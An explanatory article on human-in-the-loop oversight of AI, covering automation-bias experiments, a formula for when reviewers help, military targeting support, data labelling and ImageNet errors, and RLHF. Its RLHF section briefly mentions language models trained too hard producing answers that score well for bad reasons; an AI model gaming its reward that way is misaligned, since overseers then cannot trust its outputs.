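# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions, from data labelling to war and crisis command

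## What a human in the loop does, and when the check adds anything

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or supply each decision of an automated system before that decision takes effect. Hospitals, welfare offices, technology companies and armies all use artificial intelligence (AI) with a human in the loop, usually because they expect the person to notice the machine's mistakes. How well people do this depends heavily on the type of work.

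Someone labelling photographs to train or test a model might mark the cyclist in a street scene. Everything she needs is in the picture, she can look at it for longer if she is unsure, and a colleague can label the same picture as a check. An officer who approves air strikes recommended by software has a location and a description of what is there, but the recommendation is based on a mass of sensor data that he did not collect and has little time to retrace. In the war of the United States and Israel against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used a targeting system called Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes, work that had once taken hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

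Both people are in the loop. A person is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can intervene, and *out of* the loop when the system acts and nobody can stop it. The officer's software is a decision-support system, which gathers data and recommends an action, leaving the formal decision to a person. Anyone who accepts, changes or rejects an AI output is its reviewer, whether they are a radiologist, a dispatcher or a colonel.

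Reviewers can make two opposite kinds of mistake. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is right, or trusting it less than equally good advice from a human. Kahn and colleagues, who measured both in officer cadets, point out that people with strong automation bias can show little algorithm aversion, but people without that bias aren't necessarily averse. They may follow the advice when it is likely right and override it when it is likely wrong, which is calibrated reliance.

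### Early research on automation

These distinctions are older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, graded the division of labour between operator and computer into ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later set out the same scale for automation in general. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, and at the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto it. At the tenth, the computer decides and acts without involving the person. The line between in the loop and on the loop therefore falls between levels five and six. The scale ranks only formal authority, so an operator at level five who approves every suggestion without checking ranks the same as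 one who checks them all.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, explains why an operator might drift into approving everything. Designers automate a task because they think the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Experiments had already found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not cure this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual control skills also decay with disuse, yet a takeover is likely to demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, even a diligent monitor cannot check those decisions as they happen and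 so has "an impossible task".

Sixteen years later, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this failure. They had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to gauges and to waypoints on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's account of the work for NASA, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events. On six others it gave no prompt when a response was needed, and on the last six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate, but they still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, against 0.18 in the group without an aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives.

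People's stated trust in a system is evidently a poor guide to what they do with its advice. The students underestimated the machine, guessing that it gave notice of events about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith seems unlikely to explain their behaviour. Professional pilots behaved in a similar way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine on a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

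Skitka also tested remedies in a second study, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did telling participants they must verify every directive or showing the word "Verify" beside it on the screen. Telling participants in advance about the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change errors of omission.

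### When a reviewer raises accuracy

A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and whether the check is worth having depends on the balance. Suppose that the system alone gives the right answer with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones. The answers that are right at the end are the right ones that the reviewer left alone, *a*(1 − *s*), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer put right, (1 − *a*)*c*:

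final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the system's own accuracy *a* leaves the reviewer's contribution, (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*. This is positive only when

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

On the left is how many times likelier the reviewer is to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. On the right are the odds that the system is right, which are 9 to 1 at an accuracy of 0.90 and 99 to 1 at 0.99. Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, so that *c* = 0.60, *s* = 0.05 and the ratio is 12. Over 1,000 cases the results are these:

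| System's accuracy | Odds that it is right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 120 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.880 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.915 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 30 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 0.9325 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 6 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 0.9465 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the system's accuracy is 0.90, the check raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. At 0.99, it lowers accuracy by more than four points, because there are few errors left to catch and nearly a thousand right answers to spoil. The check stops helping once the system's accuracy reaches about 0.923. To improve on the system that is right 99% of the time, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 165.

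The condition does not include the reviewer's own accuracy at the task. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results, provided they know when to step in. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses the same accounting for AI models that check other AI models' answers to 150 competition-mathematics questions, counting "rescues" against "regressions". In one arrangement, the checking method ran eight programs and replaced the original answer when at least five agreed on a different one. Per 100 questions, this corrected 2.81 answers and spoiled 0.67. Requiring six to agree corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. No people took part, so the figures can only illustrate human review, but they show how a higher bar for stepping in can lower *s* with little reduction in *c*.

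Skitka's experiment provides figures for people. The aid was right on 88 events in 100, so *a* = 0.88. The students handled 5.64 of its twelve failures correctly, which makes *c* 0.47. They responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events where it was right, which makes *s* about 0.056. (Some of those losses were presumably slips under time pressure rather than rejected advice, but the effect on accuracy is the same.) The ratio of *c* to *s* is 8.3 and the odds are 7.3, so the students helped slightly. Their final score was 88.67, against 88 for the aid alone and 83.68 for students without one. If they had ignored the false directives and noticed the unprompted events as often as the unaided group did, they would have scored about 95. Automation bias removed most of the benefit a human check could have added.

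A person's *c* and *s* can both vary. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection. Signal detection theory separates an observer's readiness to report a signal from the ability to tell a signal from noise. A reviewer who becomes readier to object will catch more errors but also spoil more right answers. To raise *c* without raising *s*, the reviewer needs something else, such as more time, better evidence or more skill.

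Making a system more accurate can lower *c*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, notes that better systems make the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. A review of experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The value of 0.60 kept for *c* in the bottom row of the table is therefore probably too high.

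The value of a human check also depends on what the screen shows. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help for people checking factual claims, on cases where the model had low confidence. Forms that gave the model's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did most harm when it was wrong. Giving raters only the evidence the system had gathered, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the cases the model had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance.

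People also err by rejecting correct advice. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI was right 77% of the time, yet people were unlikely to change their minds when its correct advice contradicted them. Having a person and the AI judge separately, with a second person settling any disagreement, was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. The improvement came from keeping more of the AI's right answers, since the procedure was no better at filtering out the wrong ones.

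### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake as equal, which is seldom how anyone affected by one would count it. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation may kill people who should never have been a target, whereas an officer who refuses a right one loses an opportunity that may come again. Let each system error that gets past the reviewer cost *L*, and each right answer that the reviewer spoils cost *k*. The reviewer then reduces the total loss when

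*c*/*s* > (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*k*/*L*)

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this is the earlier condition. For the system with an accuracy of 0.99 and the reviewer whose ratio is 12, the reviewer is worth having if an uncorrected error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. If it does 20 times as much, the ten errors in 1,000 unreviewed recommendations do 200 units of harm. With the reviewer, four errors remain and do 80 units of harm. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 49.5 correct recommendations, which adds 49.5 units, for a total of 129.5. The check reduces the harm by about a third, although it lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.9465.

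This is a reasonable argument for keeping a reviewer who makes the system less accurate, but it depends on the value of *L*/*k*, which no experiment can determine. By the same reasoning, a reviewer must perform better to be useful where the worse mistake is to doubt a correct alarm, as it may be for a dispatcher or an air-defence crew. Review also takes time and attention, which the formula leaves out. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* holds, following earlier work by Endsley and Kaber, that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure.

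The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by 50%.

### Three purposes of a human in the loop

A person may be in the loop for reasons other than improving decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a law might require a human, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. Three purposes matter most for judging whether a check works: catching the system's errors, supplying knowledge it lacks, and bearing responsibility for the outcome.

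People usually want a human in the loop to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the error rate was 44% when a person had reviewed the case. Almost any reviewer would improve on a system that inaccurate, but many false accusations still got through review.

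A human can also supply knowledge that the system lacks, even when the system has made no mistake on the information it had. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. That estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct it. The formula covers this case if "right" means right for the actual patient. By that standard, *a* can be well below the score the developer measured on test data, which makes the doctor more useful. A doctor who sees only the same record as the software lacks this advantage.

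Someone must also answer for a decision, and an organisation can meet that demand by having a named person sign it off. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, its crew had lost track of which station was steering, and the on-screen notice was too small for the helmsmen to realise that the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the same navigation system, as Crootof and colleagues recount. They use M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for events that he or she had little power to change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against making scapegoats of the people in them.

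People can sensibly be held responsible for things they don't directly control. Navy F/A-18 pilots remain responsible for the aircraft during a catapult launch, but they keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer does better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that a human in the loop can give "a false sense of security". An institution is wrong to treat a responsible person's presence as evidence that someone is catching errors. A reviewer who approves everything changes no decisions, so *c* = 0, *s* = 0 and final accuracy is exactly *a*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

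Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making airline pilots accountable would lead them to check the automation in simulated flights. The imposed accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. More careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

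## Labelling images and text for training

A label is the answer that a person attaches to an example used to train or test a model, such as "hostile" for a comment on social media. Traditionally, people label examples from scratch and the model learns to reproduce their answers. More recently, developers have had models propose labels for people to review. People make mistakes either way, and researchers have worked on ways to catch those mistakes since at least the 1970s.

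### A labelling project from start to finish

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to train a small model to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German comments on TikTok. The researchers collected 277,902 usable comments, used a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) to pick out the 25,974 about immigration, and had people label 5,000 of these.

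Their instructions had to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a first pilot, ten workers hired through Prolific, a website for small paid research tasks, judged only whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was 0.175, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They had drawn the line between policy and people in different places. The researchers therefore asked two questions instead, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

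Eight new workers took a qualification test of 50 comments, which were interspersed with attention checks that told the reader which answers to select. One worker got only two of three checks right and was excluded. Another passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone about negative portrayal, so the researchers dropped that person too. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. A project can also catch people who read but misjudge, by hiding real examples with known answers among the tasks. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues did this in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) with workers who checked outlines drawn around objects.

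The six remaining labellers all judged a further 200 comments. Three of them judged each of the next 950, and one judged each of the last 3,800. The comments with several labels became the test set, where a wrong label would distort every later score, and the rest became the training set. An expert then labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert matched the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the labellers had been unanimous and on 71.8% of those where they had split.

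Here the expert only checked the crowd's labels, and the majority vote decided each one. Other projects let an expert settle disputes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled remarks in several languages for what they reveal about the speaker, an expert reviewed a set of disputed items and decided their final labels.

### Measuring agreement

Across all 120 comments, the expert and the majority agreed 88.3% of the time. Some of that is luck, because two people who both answer "not hostile" most of the time will often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would explain. The totals that Hakimi and colleagues report imply this table:

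| | Expert: hostile | Expert: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: hostile | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Majority: not hostile | 6 | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 36 | 84 | 120 |

The observed agreement is *p*ₒ = (30 + 76)/120 = 0.883. If the two had answered at random but kept their own rates of "hostile", they would both have said "hostile" in 38/120 × 36/120 = 0.095 of cases and both "not hostile" in 82/120 × 84/120 = 0.478. Chance agreement is therefore *p*ₑ = 0.573, and

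κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.883 − 0.573)/(1 − 0.573) = 0.73

The expert achieved 73% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two labellers. The six crowd workers reached an alpha of only 0.43 to 0.49 among themselves.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, labelling the texts themselves. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45.

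Poor agreement between labellers often comes from unclear instructions. For one of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and their own agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

### Why voting works and how it fails

Suppose that three labellers each judge an example independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

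0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three mediocre labellers together are thus right 89.6% of the time, and five would be right 94.2%. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of labellers grows.

These figures depend on labellers making errors independently. Suppose instead that one example in ten misleads every labeller in the same way, and that their errors on the rest are independent. If each labeller is right on eight-ninths of the other examples, individual accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote is then 86.9% accurate with three labellers and 89.0% with five, and adding more cannot raise it above 90%. Kappa does not reveal the errors on the misleading examples, because the labellers all agree on the same wrong answer.

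A plain vote also counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. If three labellers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best labeller alone. If the accuracies were known, each vote could be weighted by the odds that the labeller is right, which are 9 to 1 for the careful labeller and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and the careful labeller says yes while the other two say no. The odds then favour yes by 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1.

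Usually nobody knows how accurate each labeller is, because there are no right answers to score them against. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy without those answers. It starts by treating the majority answer to each example as right. It then scores every labeller against those answers, separately for each category, so that a person who says "hostile" too readily gets a different profile from one who says it too rarely. It uses these profiles to recalculate the probability of each answer for each example. The method alternates between the two calculations until the figures stop changing significantly.

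This method works well when labellers vary in quality, but it doesn't correct shared mistakes, because it rates labellers who make the same mistake as reliable when they agree. A single profile for each labeller can also be too crude. In the TikTok project, one of the six labellers called 37% of the comments in the main round hostile, while the others ranged from 16% to 29%. The gap was concentrated in certain topics, especially welfare and economic competition.

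### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show, was for years the standard test of image recognition. Its builders took categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered the category names into image search engines. They then hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the results. The workers saw a category's definition and a set of images, and picked the images that contained the object.

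Several people voted on every image. For each category, at least ten people voted on a first sample, and Russakovsky and colleagues used those votes to estimate how much agreement the remaining images would need. An image might need five votes to be labelled "Burmese cat" but far fewer to be labelled "cat". Independent checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct in a sample of mammal and vehicle categories, and the dataset's builders found five errors when they inspected 1,500 test images.

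Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found many more. They had a model estimate the probability of each category for every example in ten widely used test sets, and flagged the examples where the model most clearly preferred a different category from the one on the label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five saw the labelled object. On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Seven of the ten sets show the range:

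| Test set | Content | Examples | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small images, 10 categories | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% (estimate) |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small images, 100 categories | 10,000 | 5.85% |
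| QuickDraw | sketches | 50,426,266 | 10.12% (estimate) |

These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the model had not flagged. People reviewed the 5,440 ImageNet labels that the model did flag and found that 2,916 were wrong and 2,524 were right. Changing every flagged label without this review would have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) argue that so many errors got through a vote that seemed 99.7% accurate because of the question workers were asked. Workers saw one proposed label and said whether it fitted, without knowing the alternatives. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a person who isn't a dog expert will accept a picture of one as another. If the search engine had returned the wrong breed, every voter was likely to make the same mistake, and extra votes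 only made the wrong label seem more reliable. The independent checkers presumably faced the same kind of question, which would explain why they found so few errors. More than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues examined also contained objects from more than one category, and in nearly a third of those, most people thought the label did not describe the main object.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough correction so far. The team trained seven labellers in-house and gave them related categories together, so that they could compare the easily confused ones. The labellers could raise doubtful cases in a group chat, and the definitions changed as they did. The team found that about 12% of the original labels in the 50,000-image validation set were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed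 nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The team traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that the snake was a sidewinder. The 12% error rate is higher than the earlier 5.83% at least partly because people looked at every image and used revised definitions.

Errors on this scale have done less harm than one might expect. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the wrong labels they had found in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the ranking of models did not change. But larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic errors. On the mislabelled images, they scored better than smaller models against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. If the share of such images rose by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) independently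 relabelled the validation set and found that recent models had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested.

Researchers have since used models' failures to find bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) screened ImageNet-V2, a later test set built in much the same way, for images that many models get wrong. One screen left 2,061 images. People relabelled these and confirmed only 265 as showing just the category on the label.

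### When a model helps with the labelling

A model can choose which examples people label without proposing any answers itself. In active learning, developers train the model on a small labelled set, use it to score the unlabelled examples, and send people those with the least certain predictions. They then retrain it with the new labels and repeat. They hope the model will learn more from 500 well-chosen labels than from 500 random ones. Hakimi and colleagues simulated this, starting with 30 comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried four rules for choosing the comments, and none reliably beat random choice. They attribute this to the pool already consisting of comments on immigration, which left active learning little irrelevant material to skip.

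More often, the model suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them plant errors of known kinds. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught 31% of numbers that were in the right place but broke one of the counting rules, although the rules were printed on every screen. The share of errors that a reviewer corrects, *c* in the earlier formula, evidently depends on the kind of error as much as on the reviewer.

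Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct answers, and their accuracy hardly changed. People who had earlier expressed doubts about AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

When labelling requires interpretation, an AI's suggestions can change which labels people choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to tag remarks from community conversations with themes, mostly about vaccination and Covid-19. When labellers worked unaided, a majority of five labellers chose only 40% of the tags GPT-4 suggested for the New York conversations. When labellers saw the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%. The number of remarks tagged "basing decisions on data"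 rose from 4 in 200 to 19.

Labels that people make with a model's help are unreliable for testing that model. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 on F1 against labels people had made unaided and 0.79 against labels they had made with GPT-4's help. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false tags.

The suggestions also didn't save time. Labellers took 54 seconds per remark without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. Beck and colleagues cite other researchers who found that pre-labelling saves time and money. Perhaps it does so when checking an answer is much quicker than producing one. That may not be the case for remarks, which a person must read and interpret either way.

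Suggestions can also improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions were more accurate and agreed more with one another. They still overturned many bad suggestions, including 101 that they changed from "support" to "unrelated" or "neutral".

The obvious way to keep the benefit without the anchoring is to let the person answer first. *WhoSaidIt* showed people the model's labels only after they had given their own, and the model's labels then revealed details they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This fits the finding in *Beyond AI advice* that separate judgements work better than advice. A second look is often worthwhile. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with trained labellers on difficult ImageNet images, the labellers conceded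 or adopted the model's answer about half the time.

Crowd workers sometimes paste the task into a chatbot, so the project gets model labels instead of human ones. If three workers consult the same chatbot, the vote counts one opinion three times, and the measured agreement goes up. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for the 165 crowd workers in their study and added checks for bots.

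### When models label alone

Whether labelling needs people depends on the kind of label. When sorting texts into categories, recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models on their 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, alpha was 0.61 among the students and 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest. On the other seven, it was 0.28 among the students and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and the same models. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The students had neither trained together nor discussed hard cases, so a practised team would probably set a higher standard. *Auto-Features* (2026) reports a similar result for checking links in a collection of texts about car equipment, with a kappa of 0.682 between model and person and 0.641 between two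 people.

Models do less well at marking the exact words that make up an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which people marking translation errors consistently agreed with each other more than with LLMs. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes research in which small changes to the prompt altered the labels and models missed the context that sarcasm and hate speech depend on. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, advises checking on every new task whether a model beats trained non-experts.

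However, hate speech no longer looks like a clear weakness for machine labelling. In the TikTok project, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. A classifier trained on the machine's labels outperformed one trained on the human labels in three of four versions. Part of that advantage came from having more labels, though GPT-5.2 roughly matched or slightly exceeded the human labels even on the same 3,800 comments. The advantage also depended on the two-question format that the researchers originally devised for people.

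The averages hide systematic errors. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the gap was larger for the open model Qwen3.5. In 26 of the 29 cases where Qwen3.5 and the expert disagreed, Qwen3.5 had labelled the comment hostile and the expert had not. Mistakes made by a crowd partly cancel out, but a single model will tend to repeat the same mistake across similar comments. Classifiers trained on machine labels also made more of their errors with high confidence. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore miss more errors. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that machine labels can largely replace human ones for training, but that people remain essential for judging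 the result.

### Expert labellers, pay and working conditions

As models take over routine labelling, companies are paying for knowledge that crowd workers lack and that combining their votes can't supply. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, for finely divided categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people doing this work include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

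凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, follows a former content marketer who joined Mercor, a company that sells training data. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced it was cancelled.

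The evidence that better pay produces better labels is weak. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. The earlier studies they review had mixed results for performance pay and showed no consistent gain from higher fixed pay. Higher pay also doesn't help people who don't understand the labelling rule.

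Other working conditions probably matter more. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists inadequate training, time pressure and unclear measures of quality among US data workers' complaints, along with low wages. The union has an interest in the matter, but these conditions would be expected to make labels less accurate. Clearer rules more than doubled agreement in the political science task, and the ImageNet team relied on labellers who could ask about edge cases. Workers who join a project for two days and don't know its purpose have little chance to learn how to label its difficult cases.

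### Why labelling forgives mistakes

Labelling is an easy place to keep a human in the loop, even with poorly trained people and misleading suggestions. A project can test its labellers before relying on them by giving them examples with known answers. The TikTok project lost very little by dismissing two of its eight candidates. A project can also pay for more judgements where it needs them. The remaining six TikTok labellers supplied about 8,150 judgements for $416, so a second opinion on a comment cost roughly five cents. Nobody has to answer within seconds, and a hard case can wait for an expert.

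Independent errors average out, and those that remain rarely do much damage individually. A single wrong label among ImageNet's 1.2 million training images has almost no effect on the finished model, and Northcutt and colleagues cite research suggesting that models learn well despite many wrong labels. Errors that labellers share are more serious because voting doesn't remove them, and a model trained on them may repeat them in use. But people can check the examples again, as Volkov and colleagues are now doing with photographs first labelled by 2012.

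## Ranking answers to train language models

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer for a labeller to supply. A model asked for a short poem about a goldfish, for example, could write thousands of acceptable ones, some better than others. Developers therefore show raters two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. The resulting preference label records only that the rater thought one answer better than the alternatives, so the chosen answer may still be wrong. The main reason for using this method, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

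### From comparisons to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but unreliable at following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses three steps to train the model to follow instructions more reliably.

People write good answers to a sample of requests, and developers train a language model to imitate those answers. People then compare the model's own answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a request a single number as its score. Finally, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person takes part in this last step, so it can cover far more answers than anyone could read.

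The scores get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

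Developers train the reward model with a penalty of −ln P for each choice a person made, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model scored answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. When people choose A over B in 73% of comparisons of some kind, the total is smallest if A scores one point above B.

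A reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those people have compared, and training a language model too hard to raise its reward score can produce strange answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score, β ln(*p*_new/*p*_old), where *p*_new is the probability the language model now gives to an answer and *p*_old is the probability it gave before this stage of training. A small β lets training change the model a lot to raise the score.

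### InstructGPT

The classic example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The training data included written answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to 33,000. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, because ranking nine answers yields 36 of them.

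The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while random choices would have agreed on half. A separate group who had labelled none of that data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of labellers it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers it had not learned from with 69.6%. It therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

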